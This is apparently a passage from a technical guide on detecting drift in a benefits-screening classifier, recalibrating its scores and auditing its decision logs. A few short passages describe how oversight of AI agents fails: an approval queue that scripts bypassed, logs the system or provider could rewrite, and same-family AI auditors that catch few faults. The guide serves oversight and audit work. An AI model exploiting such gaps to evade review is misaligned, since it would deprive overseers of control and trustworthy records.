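Early labels tend to come from complaints, so they include a disproportionate share of wrong decisions. If the office fed labels into a CUSUM chart as they arrived, it could get a false alarm. It is safer to wait until a whole week's sample has labels.

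Some organisations extrapolate from the early labels. If 60% of fraud cases usually come to light within 30 days, 30 cases known by then suggest a total of 50. But if customers become slower to report fraud and only 40% of cases come to light in that time, the same 50 cases produce 20 early reports and an estimate of 33, so fraud seems to have fallen by a third.

Labels for applications that raised no alert have to come from the check sample. For a single comparison with a known rate, the standard formula for its size is

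n = (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. When the odds doubled, errors among the 9,500 applications without an alert rose from 205 to 384, or from 2.2% to 4.0%. With the unrounded rates, the formula gives about 570 applications.

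The office would expect about 12 errors in such a sample before the change and 23 after it, and should raise an alarm at 20 or more. The reviews take about 143 hours, more than the 125 hours the office spends on its alerts. Even so, the first month's test would miss one in five changes of this size.

Smaller changes take many more reviews to detect, about 2,600 for a rise from 2.2% to 3.0%. The calculation also treats the old rate as known, which is reasonable here only because reviewers once checked a whole month. An office without that benchmark would have to compare two samples of about 1,330 applications each.

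### Monitors that work without labels

Labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so some tools estimate performance from the scores alone. One such method is confidence-based performance estimation, from the monitoring company NannyML. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the alerts is the expected precision, and the sum of all scores below the threshold is the expected number of missed cases. For the office's recalibrated scores, this gives a precision of 45% and 205 missed cases, and both figures are correct.

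The scores did not change in the month when the odds doubled, so the method would report 45% and 205 again, although the true figures were 60% and 384. The estimate depends on the calibration that the office wants to check, and Solozobov notes that the estimate is typically too optimistic after such a change.

Another method reweights old labelled cases to match the new inputs. In the earlier example of the new district, second-language applicants went from 100 to 200 of the 300 applications with a score of 0.30, and the true error rate for that score rose to 40%. Counting each old second-language case twice and each of the others as half a case gives an estimate of 40% without any new labels, whereas the scores alone would still give 30%.

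But reweighting works only if both groups make mistakes as often as before. Methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026), but a new income rule changes that relation.

Solozobov tested label-free monitors on about 590,000 online transactions from a reference month and five later months. When noise distorted some of the inputs, the monitors' combined reading departed from normal in all five later months. When Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the fraud cases as legitimate, the reading stayed normal throughout, even though the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

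The second result was certain in advance because the monitors never use labels. This is a logical limit that no better detector can remove. The first result makes the monitors look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the test compared each distorted month with an undistorted copy of the same month, which no real operator has.

Label-free monitors work when the change is visible in the inputs. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on wireless networks, where radio signals began to arrive from new locations or showed new kinds of fault. The monitors detected these changes with F1 scores between 0.80 and 1.00. In the office, the equivalent would be forms for an unfamiliar benefit.

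A monitor can also follow the true error for a while and then stop. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, trained a model on Telegram messages from January 2026 to predict which messages people would forward most. The monitor's signal was the average chance of error according to the model's own probabilities:

| Month | Monitor | True error |
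|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

Shakhovska and colleagues report that the monitor tracks the rise in error, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but five data points give that claim little support. From March to May, the signal fell slightly and levelled off while the true error rose by 7 percentage points, so anyone relying on the monitor in May would have wrongly concluded that the error had stopped rising.

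The label-free signals were still useful for choosing which messages to leave to a person. When the model answered only the 70% of messages with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. An office can use such signals to decide where to look and when to label an extra sample, but a lack of alerts isn't evidence that the scores are calibrated.

### Correcting the scores

Once enough labelled cases confirm that the scores are wrong, the office can recalibrate them. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds, in the form used in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026):

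temperature scaling: logit(new score) = logit(s) / T
Platt scaling: logit(new score) = a + b · logit(s)

Software chooses T, or a and b, to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible under the new scores. Temperature scaling assumes that 0.5 is already right and that the only error is that scores are too extreme or too cautious. Platt scaling can also move all scores up or down, but it assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale describes the error.

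Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the score rises. It fits the outcomes as closely as possible with a step function that never decreases. If 100 applications with a score of 0.3 contain 30 errors and 100 with a score of 0.4 contain 20, it merges the two groups and gives both a score of 0.25, their combined error rate.

The office's raw scores show how much the assumptions matter:

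| Raw score | Observed rate | Temperature (T = 0.85) | Platt (a = −1.05, b = 0.89) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For a raw score of 0.85, Platt scaling gives −1.05 + 0.89 · 1.73 = 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Temperature scaling raises the same score to 0.88, further from the true 0.60. The scores of the 8,000 applications in the lowest group are too high, and temperature scaling can lower them only by making every score more extreme.

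Isotonic regression reproduces the observed rates exactly because they already rise with the score. This match doesn't prove that the correction is good, since the method would reproduce chance deviations just as closely. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that isotonic regression may overfit small samples and can disturb the ranking by giving different scores the same value. With a few hundred labelled cases, Platt scaling is probably safer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) recommends Platt scaling especially for S-shaped distortions, which are common in boosted trees, a widely used type of model for tabular data.

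The best correction method also varies in tests on real data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared methods on models that predict which customers will cancel a phone contract. Isotonic regression worked best for four of five models. Temperature scaling failed on scores that clustered at two peaks, and Platt scaling made an already well-calibrated model slightly worse.

The log should record how the recalibration method was applied as well as its name. For example, some software applies Platt scaling to the probabilities instead of their log-odds, which gives different results. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, tests both versions and calls the log-odds version the more natural one.

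The base-rate adjustment used in the sepsis example needs the fewest labels. It assumes that only the ratio of faulty to correct applications has changed, and that applications of each kind still look the same as before.

The office's doubled odds break that assumption, because the same forms became more likely to be wrong. The base rate rose from 4.3% to 6.8%, so the adjustment multiplies the odds by

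(0.068 / 0.932) / (0.043 / 0.957) = 1.63

with unrounded rates, although the true factor is 2. A score of 0.15 becomes 0.22, when the true rate is 0.26. Across all applications the adjusted scores predict about 597 errors, and there are 682. To find the factor of 2, the office has to fit the intercept a on labelled cases from the whole range of scores, with b fixed at 1.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

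Conformal prediction leaves the scores unchanged and uses them to build a set of possible answers for each case. With a target of 90%, it guarantees that these sets contain the right answer in at least 90% of cases on average. To find the cutoff for including an answer, the system takes n labelled cases and calculates 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer for each. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and picks the one at position 0.90 · (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, that is the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.72, the set for a new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.28.

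The guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, as long as the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. But it holds on average across cases, which makes it weak when errors are rare.

With the office's recalibrated scores and a large sample, the cutoff is 0.15. The sets then contain the right answer for 93.4% of applications but for only 45 of the 430 faulty ones. Of the other faulty applications, 205 get the single answer "no error" and 180 get an empty set. The office would presumably send those 180 to a reviewer. A separate cutoff for faulty applications would help, but many more sets would then contain both answers.

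Drift breaks the assumption of exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on. In the Telegram test, the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 93% in January to 82% in May. Weighted versions of the method can compensate for a known change in the inputs, but not for a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes.

The share can also stay on target when the system has become much worse. In the month when the office's odds doubled, the share would fall only from 93.4% to 91.6%, even though missed cases almost doubled.

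### When recalibration is not enough

None of these corrections can put a faulty application above a correct one that the model scored higher. The office should therefore check the AUROC on fresh labelled cases before it recalibrates. The AUROC was still 0.84 after the odds doubled, so a correction was worthwhile. If the scores had no longer tended to rank faulty applications above correct ones, correct recalibration would give every application a score near the base rate, so none would reach the threshold of 0.25 and alerts would stop.

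Retraining is the better remedy when the model ranks cases poorly, when it faces a kind of case that was not in its training data, or when the same score means different things for different groups and the office has too few labels to correct each group separately. It requires labels from the new conditions. From old labels, the model would learn the old income rule again, and from labels on alerts that nobody read, it would learn the reviewers' habits.

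Organisations can't wait for a new model before deciding whether to take a system out of use. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on a small random sample of recent cases. The rule compares an upper limit for the current error rate, calculated from the sample, with the highest rate the organisation will accept. If the upper limit is below that rate, the system keeps running and simple corrections such as recalibration are enough. If it is above, people take over the decisions while the organisation restores an earlier version or retrains the model.

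For the office, 23 errors in 570 applications without an alert are a rate of 4.0%, with an ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.4%. If it tolerates 5%, the rule tells it to stop automatic handling, even though the estimate itself is below 5%. (Lamaakal and colleagues use a wider margin, which stays valid when someone repeats the check.)

Reviewing all 10,000 applications after a complete handover would take 2,500 hours a month, so the office would need to limit the handover to the affected type of application or accept delays. It should decide which to do before an alarm occurs. Returning to an earlier model version wouldn't help with a new income rule, though it might help after a faulty update.

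### The order of work after an alarm

The office should confirm an alarm on new cases, because the cases that triggered it probably make the problem look worse than it is. It should also look for simpler explanations, such as default scores, an unannounced model version or careless labels. A second, blind review of a few dozen alerts would show whether the reviewers or the scores have changed. If the possible harm is serious, people should handle the affected cases in the meantime.

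Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating the scores and carrying on. They suggest first asking people who know the field whether the model, the conditions or the types of case have changed. If applicants misunderstand an income rule, for example, a clearer form may halve the errors within weeks, and a correction fitted to the bad month's data would then make the scores too high.

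If the cause is likely to last, the office fits the correction on one set of labelled cases, tests it on later ones, and then has to reconsider the threshold. The cost rule still gives 0.25, but the 500 applications that used to score 0.15 now score 0.26, so the number of alerts would double to 1,000. The extra reviews would take 125 hours a month, for the gain of about 430 euros calculated earlier. A threshold of 0.30 on the new scores would select the same 500 applications as before, and the office could defend that choice if it recorded the reason. The office also has to restart the CUSUM charts from zero with the new scores.

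The entry for the change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 March 2027, CUSUM chart for doubled odds, alerts only |
| Confirmation | 23 errors in 570 applications without an alert, about 12 expected |
| Cause | new income rule, in force since 1 March |
| Correction | version 2: odds of version 1 scores multiplied by 2 |
| Test | labelled cases from 22 to 31 March |
| Threshold | from 0.25 to 0.30, to keep 500 alerts a month |
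| Valid for | decisions from 1 April 2027 |
| Earlier entries | unchanged |

From April, the log shows an application's raw score of 0.85 alongside its version 1 score of 0.60 and its version 2 score of 0.75. The office leaves scores from before April unchanged. If it replaced them, an application that passed on 15 March with a score of 0.15 would appear with a score of 0.26, above the threshold of 0.25 that applied that day. A later reader of the log would conclude that the system had not applied its threshold.

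## Auditing the log

An auditor who did not build the system usually starts with an export of the log, the provider's documentation and a few quarterly reports. The order of the tests matters because each relies on the ones before it. A calibration test means little if a fifth of the scores are default values, and a comparison of two quarters is misleading if the threshold changed between them.

### From the meaning of the score to the alerts

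The auditor should ask the office and the software company separately which event the score refers to and how the system computes it. If the answers differ, or the number turns out to be a similarity score, the calibration test has to wait. Tracing ten random entries back to the original applications will quickly show whether the input references work.

Standard completeness checks are not enough to audit scores and alerts. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, flags logs that lack a system identifier, timestamp, input reference, output, operator or risk flag. It also flags logs that cover only a sample of events or have no usable link to the model version. But its list of mandatory fields includes neither the score nor the threshold, so a log could pass this check even if nobody could work out why an application raised an alert.

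The auditor next rebuilds the history of thresholds and model versions from configuration files, change requests and the provider's release notes. The log provides an independent check on that history. For each day, the auditor finds the lowest score that raised an alert and the highest score that did not. The threshold must lie between them. If the lowest score with an alert jumps from 0.26 to 0.51 on 3 May and stays there, someone probably changed the threshold that day, even if nobody recorded it.

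Version numbers also need checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) that a software package can silently load a reduced set of rules, so its name and version don't prove which rules were in force. The auditor can rerun twenty stored applications through the recorded version and compare the scores with those in the log.

With the history in place, the auditor applies the threshold of the day to every logged score and compares the result with the logged alerts:

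| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Score above the threshold, no alert | the alert function failed, the software used another threshold, or someone deleted the alert |
| Score below the threshold, alert | another signal raised the alert, or the threshold changed during the day |
| Score and threshold both logged as 0.25, no alert | the true score was 0.247 and the log rounded it |
| Alert without a score | a fixed rule raised the alert, or the score is missing |

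The auditor should list every mismatch with its time and application number, because even a small total can hide a pattern. If twelve mismatches in 30,000 applications all occurred within one hour, the alert function may have been down and other alerts may have failed too.

### Default, rounded and missing scores

Counting how often each exact score occurs, split by model version and type of input, exposes most artificial values. Jarmak describes a fault that produced such values in a tool for labelling the records of AI agents. The tool gave every label it imported from older files a confidence of 1.0. No person or model had expressed that confidence, so a calibration test of those scores would have measured only the import routine.

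If the system rounds scores to two decimals, all of them fall on multiples of 0.01, whereas a default makes one value far too common. Running a few of the affected inputs again usually shows which is the cause. The auditor also needs to find out what happened to applications without a score. Some software treats an empty field as zero, so those applications pass without review.

### Calibration, groups and periods

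After setting the defaults aside, the auditor tests calibration on the check sample, one model version at a time, and compares missed cases between groups of applicants. If the office has never drawn a check sample, it needs to draw one now, from the old applications if it still has them. A full review of 500 old applications is as informative as a review at the time would have been, provided the reviewers apply the rules in force then.

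An auditor comparing two periods should apply the higher of their two thresholds to both. When the office raised its threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 to save staff time, precision rose from 45% to 67.5%. But alerts with scores of 0.50 or more had already been 67.5% precise before the change. This check takes a few minutes and needs no new labels.

### Judging cases again

Most outcome labels in the log are the verdicts of reviewers who saw the alert. To test those verdicts, the auditor asks people who see neither the score nor the first verdict to judge a random sample of the reviewed cases. They should work from the form as the office received it, because a corrected form reveals the first verdict. The sample should also include some applications that never triggered an alert, since reviewers who know that every case triggered one will expect to find errors.

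*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, used this design. A second annotator, who saw neither the earlier labels nor any model's output, judged 150 failures and 50 steps without a failure. Agreement with the original labels for the failures, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.65 and 0.71. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

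where the expected agreement is what two people would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. In an example from Jarmak, two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 cases and disagree on ten. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would give 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.44.

Kappa can also understate agreement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) explains that reviewers get little credit for agreeing that a rare thing is absent, so kappa can be low even when they agree on nearly every case. In an extreme example from *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), two people gave the same answer in 26 of 27 cases and kappa was zero. Errors are rare in the office's check sample, so the auditor should report how many errors the first reviewers missed and how many they saw where there were none.

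The second verdict may also be wrong. If two blind reviewers disagree with each other as often as with the first reviewer, the rules for what counts as an error are probably unclear. Jarmak advises keeping every original verdict alongside the final one and recording which version of the rules applied.

### Warning signs

Some patterns in a log justify a closer look even though each of them can have an innocent cause:

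| Sign | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Precision rises while alerts fall | higher threshold; missing scores; better model | same threshold for both periods, then the check sample |
| Precision is well above the average score of the alerts | errors have become more common; reviewers confirm alerts unread | blind re-review of confirmed alerts |
| Very short review times | easy cases; alerts closed in bulk; the clock starts too late | blind re-review of the shortest reviews; one timed test review |
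| Override rate near zero | the system is nearly always right; reviewers defer to it; overriding is difficult | test cases with known errors by the system; one attempted override |
| Scores crowd just below the threshold | ordinary distribution of scores; applicants or staff adapt to the threshold | scores from before and after a change of threshold; full review of cases just below it |
| No alerts for a week | few applications; broken alert function | number of applications received; one test case that must raise an alert |

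A cluster of scores just below the threshold is easiest to interpret after the threshold has moved. Suppose tax advisers have learned which entries lead to a review and leave them out. If the office lowers its threshold from 0.70 to 0.50, the cluster will gradually move from just below 0.70 to just below 0.50. A cluster that stays where it was has nothing to do with the threshold. Full reviews can show whether the omissions matter, since applications altered to avoid review may contain errors more often than their scores imply.

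An override rate near zero may mean that an override has no effect. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold some of an AI agent's actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts bypassed the queue when a component was missing, so the system could report an approval step that had controlled nothing. The only reliable test is to reject an action and see whether it stops. Jarmak also warns that approvals can hide corrections. If a reviewer fixes every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, even though no query was fit to run as the system wrote it.

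### A quarter in which every indicator improves

Suppose the office receives 30,000 applications in each of two quarters and reports these (invented) figures:

| Reported figure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Errors found | 675 | 705 |
| Alert precision | 45% | 59% |
| Alerts closed without correction | 825 | 495 |
| Average review time | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
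| Gain from reviews (euros) | 24,000 | 32,400 |

Reviewers seem to be finding more errors in less time, with fewer false alerts.

The auditor finds that the threshold was 0.25 throughout and that the recomputed alerts match the logged ones. The model changed from version 3.2 to 3.3 on the first day of the second quarter. The count of exact scores shows 6,000 applications with a score of 0, a value that never occurred in the first quarter. All 6,000 are scanned paper forms. Version 3.3 could not read the scans, and the software recorded each missing score as 0.

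After the software company fixes the fault and scores the 6,000 forms again, 300 of them are above the threshold. The office reviews these and finds 135 errors that it would have caught in the first quarter. Until then, no paper form had raised an alert in the second quarter, so the fault harmed only people who apply on paper.

The check sample alone would probably not have revealed this. In a sample of 1,500 applications without an alert, reviewers would expect to find about 39 errors, compared with 32 in the first quarter, and chance could easily explain the difference. But about 13 of the 39 would be in applications with a score of 0, where the scores predict none.

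Precision rose even though the average score of the alerts was 0.45 in both quarters, so either errors had become more common or reviewers were confirming alerts they hadn't checked. The office now logs when a reviewer opens an alert, and 300 of the 705 confirmed alerts were open for less than 20 seconds. Blind reviewers judge 60 of these and find an error in 27, or 45%, the rate the scores predict for alerts that nobody has read. They agree with the first verdicts on a sample of the slower reviews.

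The 300 quick confirmations therefore include about 165 correct applications, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 125 to 200. If the other score groups had the same error rates as before, the figures before the repair are:

| Figure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors among confirmed alerts | 675 | 540 |
| True alert precision | 45% | 45% |
| Correct applications treated as faulty | 0 | 165 |
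| Missed cases | 615 | 750 |
| Gain from reviews (euros) | 24,000 | 8,700 |

In the last row, each correct application returned to the applicant again counts as 100 euros of harm. Each of the two faults also made the other harder to notice. Without the unread confirmations, the number of errors found would have dropped from 675 to 540, and a manager might have asked why.

### How far to trust the audit

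The audit's result depends heavily on who chose the cases, because an office that picks its own can leave out a bad week, even without meaning to. The auditor should draw the sample from the office's register of received applications, because a sample drawn from the log can't include applications that the log omits. The auditor should also wait until the quarter has ended to draw it, so that nobody can handle the sampled cases with special care.

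Another question is who holds the log. In the example, it sits on the servers of the software company, which has an interest in the outcome. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could alter it without detection:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the system's own account of what it did | the system, its operator or the provider |
| 1 | an ordinary log under the provider's control | the operator or the provider |
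| 2 | signed records with an outside witness | the provider, by inventing records before signing them |
| 3 | records from protected hardware that proves which code ran | someone who breaks the hardware protection |

An office can bring an ordinary log close to grade 2 with little extra work. Every evening, it calculates a digest of the day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry, and sends it to the auditor. If someone edits an entry a month later, the log no longer matches the digest. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logging but not this protection.

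An auditor can't count on noticing a change to the log just by reading it. In *Hearsay* (2026), twenty people judged whether records of AI agents had been altered, and only about 63% of their verdicts were correct. When five people examined such records to find out what had gone wrong, 56% of the evidence they cited was in the final code changes, which the logging system had not written. The original forms, letters to applicants and payment records give the office's auditor similar evidence from outside the log.

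Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade audits on how independent the auditor is of the audited organisation, and on whether any AI system used for the audit shares its model or other components with the audited system. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. In their model, even an auditor appointed by a regulator cannot detect a rewritten log if the only evidence is the provider's ordinary log. An internal team that uses an AI system from the same model family as the audited system catches and reports 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace and that the audited system missed.

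Both figures rest on assumptions, not measurements. The zero follows from the assumption that a rewritten log leaves no trace, though in practice a backup or an email might reveal the change. The 5.9% is the product of two assumed probabilities, and it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values. The scheme is meant for agents that act on their own. For a classifier that scores applications for a human, Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough, but the question of who can edit the log still applies.

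A log can be unaltered and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that recorded the content of 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read them only in part, and 74 of those records stopped exactly at the software's size limit. A digest of such a record would be correct but would cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend noting in every record whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what the organisation excluded and why. The office would therefore have to mention the 6,000 unreadable scans.

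Professional auditors have a similar gap in their own work. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reports that audit firms increasingly use automated tools to assess risks and obtain evidence. As Ghanem and Al-Bander report, the review found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality, and five had no indicators for them. In Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025), KPMG's UK head of audit quality called that effect "a subjective matter" and said that the firm carefully monitors the adoption of its tools. But adoption only shows how many auditors use a tool, much as the number of alerts only shows how busy the office's system is.

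The British government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026 for public bodies, also allows weak audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it recommends independent testers and logs that make a system auditable, but doesn't specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves. A public body could therefore lower its recorded risk by citing a log that its own administrator can rewrite.

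### How people and the system worked together

Even a complete and unaltered log of system events omits much of what happened around a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible, what a person had delegated to the system, or whether anyone actually exercised oversight. It proposes logging transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual role, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair misunderstandings, signs of what an answer was based on, and who owned the final decision.

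The false gun alert in Baltimore County supports this argument. A log of system events would show that the alert was promptly cancelled, which looks like a success, but not that the principal missed the cancellation. Similarly, the entry for application 20418 shows that a reviewer closed the alert without correction at 11:15, but not whether the reviewer opened the income statement or had been told to clear the queue by noon.

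The argument is weaker as a reading of the law, because Article 12 requires systems to record relevant events but doesn't mention most of these details. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) agrees that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight, but bases this mainly on Article 14, which covers oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. An office's log can therefore be lawful but still be poor evidence that anyone oversaw the system.

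According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging duties that could supply the evidence start only in December 2027. Mahale also shows that when a system works in several steps, a list of those steps may not reveal which one caused the decision. In a simple chain of four steps, two had no influence on the result. When Mahale repeated one step and let the later ones run with fresh random numbers, one of the steps without influence appeared to have exactly the same effect as the decisive one. Reusing the original random numbers distinguished the two steps in about nine runs out of ten, but this is possible only if someone recorded those numbers.

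The main objection to recording more is privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that introduced logging with Article 12 in mind. Its log identifies the customer organisation but not the person who reviewed a result. Recording the reviewer's name would require changes to the login system and could conflict with data protection. The Act requires the name only for certain systems, mainly those for remote biometric identification.

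A log of every click would also let managers monitor their staff in detail, and reviewers would adapt to being monitored. If short reviews attract attention, reviewers may leave an alert open for five minutes while they do something else. A detailed log also contains more personal data about applicants, which the office has to protect for as long as it keeps the log.

Writing a one-minute explanation for each of 500 alerts a month would add only about 8 hours to the 125 hours of review. However, reviewers who have to explain every alert will soon paste in the same sentence. A better compromise would be to log the opening time and a coded reviewer number for every alert, keep the key to those numbers away from line managers, and ask for an explanation for a random tenth of the alerts. The log should also mark fields that the office has deliberately withheld, as Jarmak recommends, so that an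 auditor doesn't mistake them for recording failures.

### What a recruitment checklist covers

A checklist for hiring systems illustrates current guidance on logs. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 requirements with 488 questions. The questions are for providers whose systems use another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist.

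The questions on logging are thorough. They cover the detection of unauthorised changes, audits of the log's completeness, and the model version and pipeline step behind each event. They also cover who approved a change to the system, whether the log includes borderline decisions, such as a candidate ranked just below the cut-off, and whether the system tracks candidates' appeals. Appeals could supply outcome labels, although mostly for people who thought they had been treated unfairly.

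Confidence scores appear in a question about which numerical thresholds trigger a log entry for a possible risk, with "confidence score < x" as an example. A provider could answer it with a threshold of 0.70 without ever having checked whether the scores match outcomes.

Elsewhere in the checklist, Punzi and colleagues mention calibration only as an example of evidence a provider might offer. They list calibration across groups among the metrics for evaluating the scores, and calibrated scores among the tools that help people interpret an output. They come closest to requiring a test when they ask for the minimum confidence below which results are unreliable, and why. A good answer would need a reliability table, but a provider could simply cite the vendor's default.

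Such a table is hard to produce for hiring. The score may measure how similar a CV is to a job description, rather than the probability of an event. Even if the provider defines an event, such as "a recruiter would invite this person to an interview", the company learns little about the people it rejected. An auditor could still ask recruiters to judge a random sample of all applications without seeing the scores, and compare how often they would invite people with high, medium and low scores.
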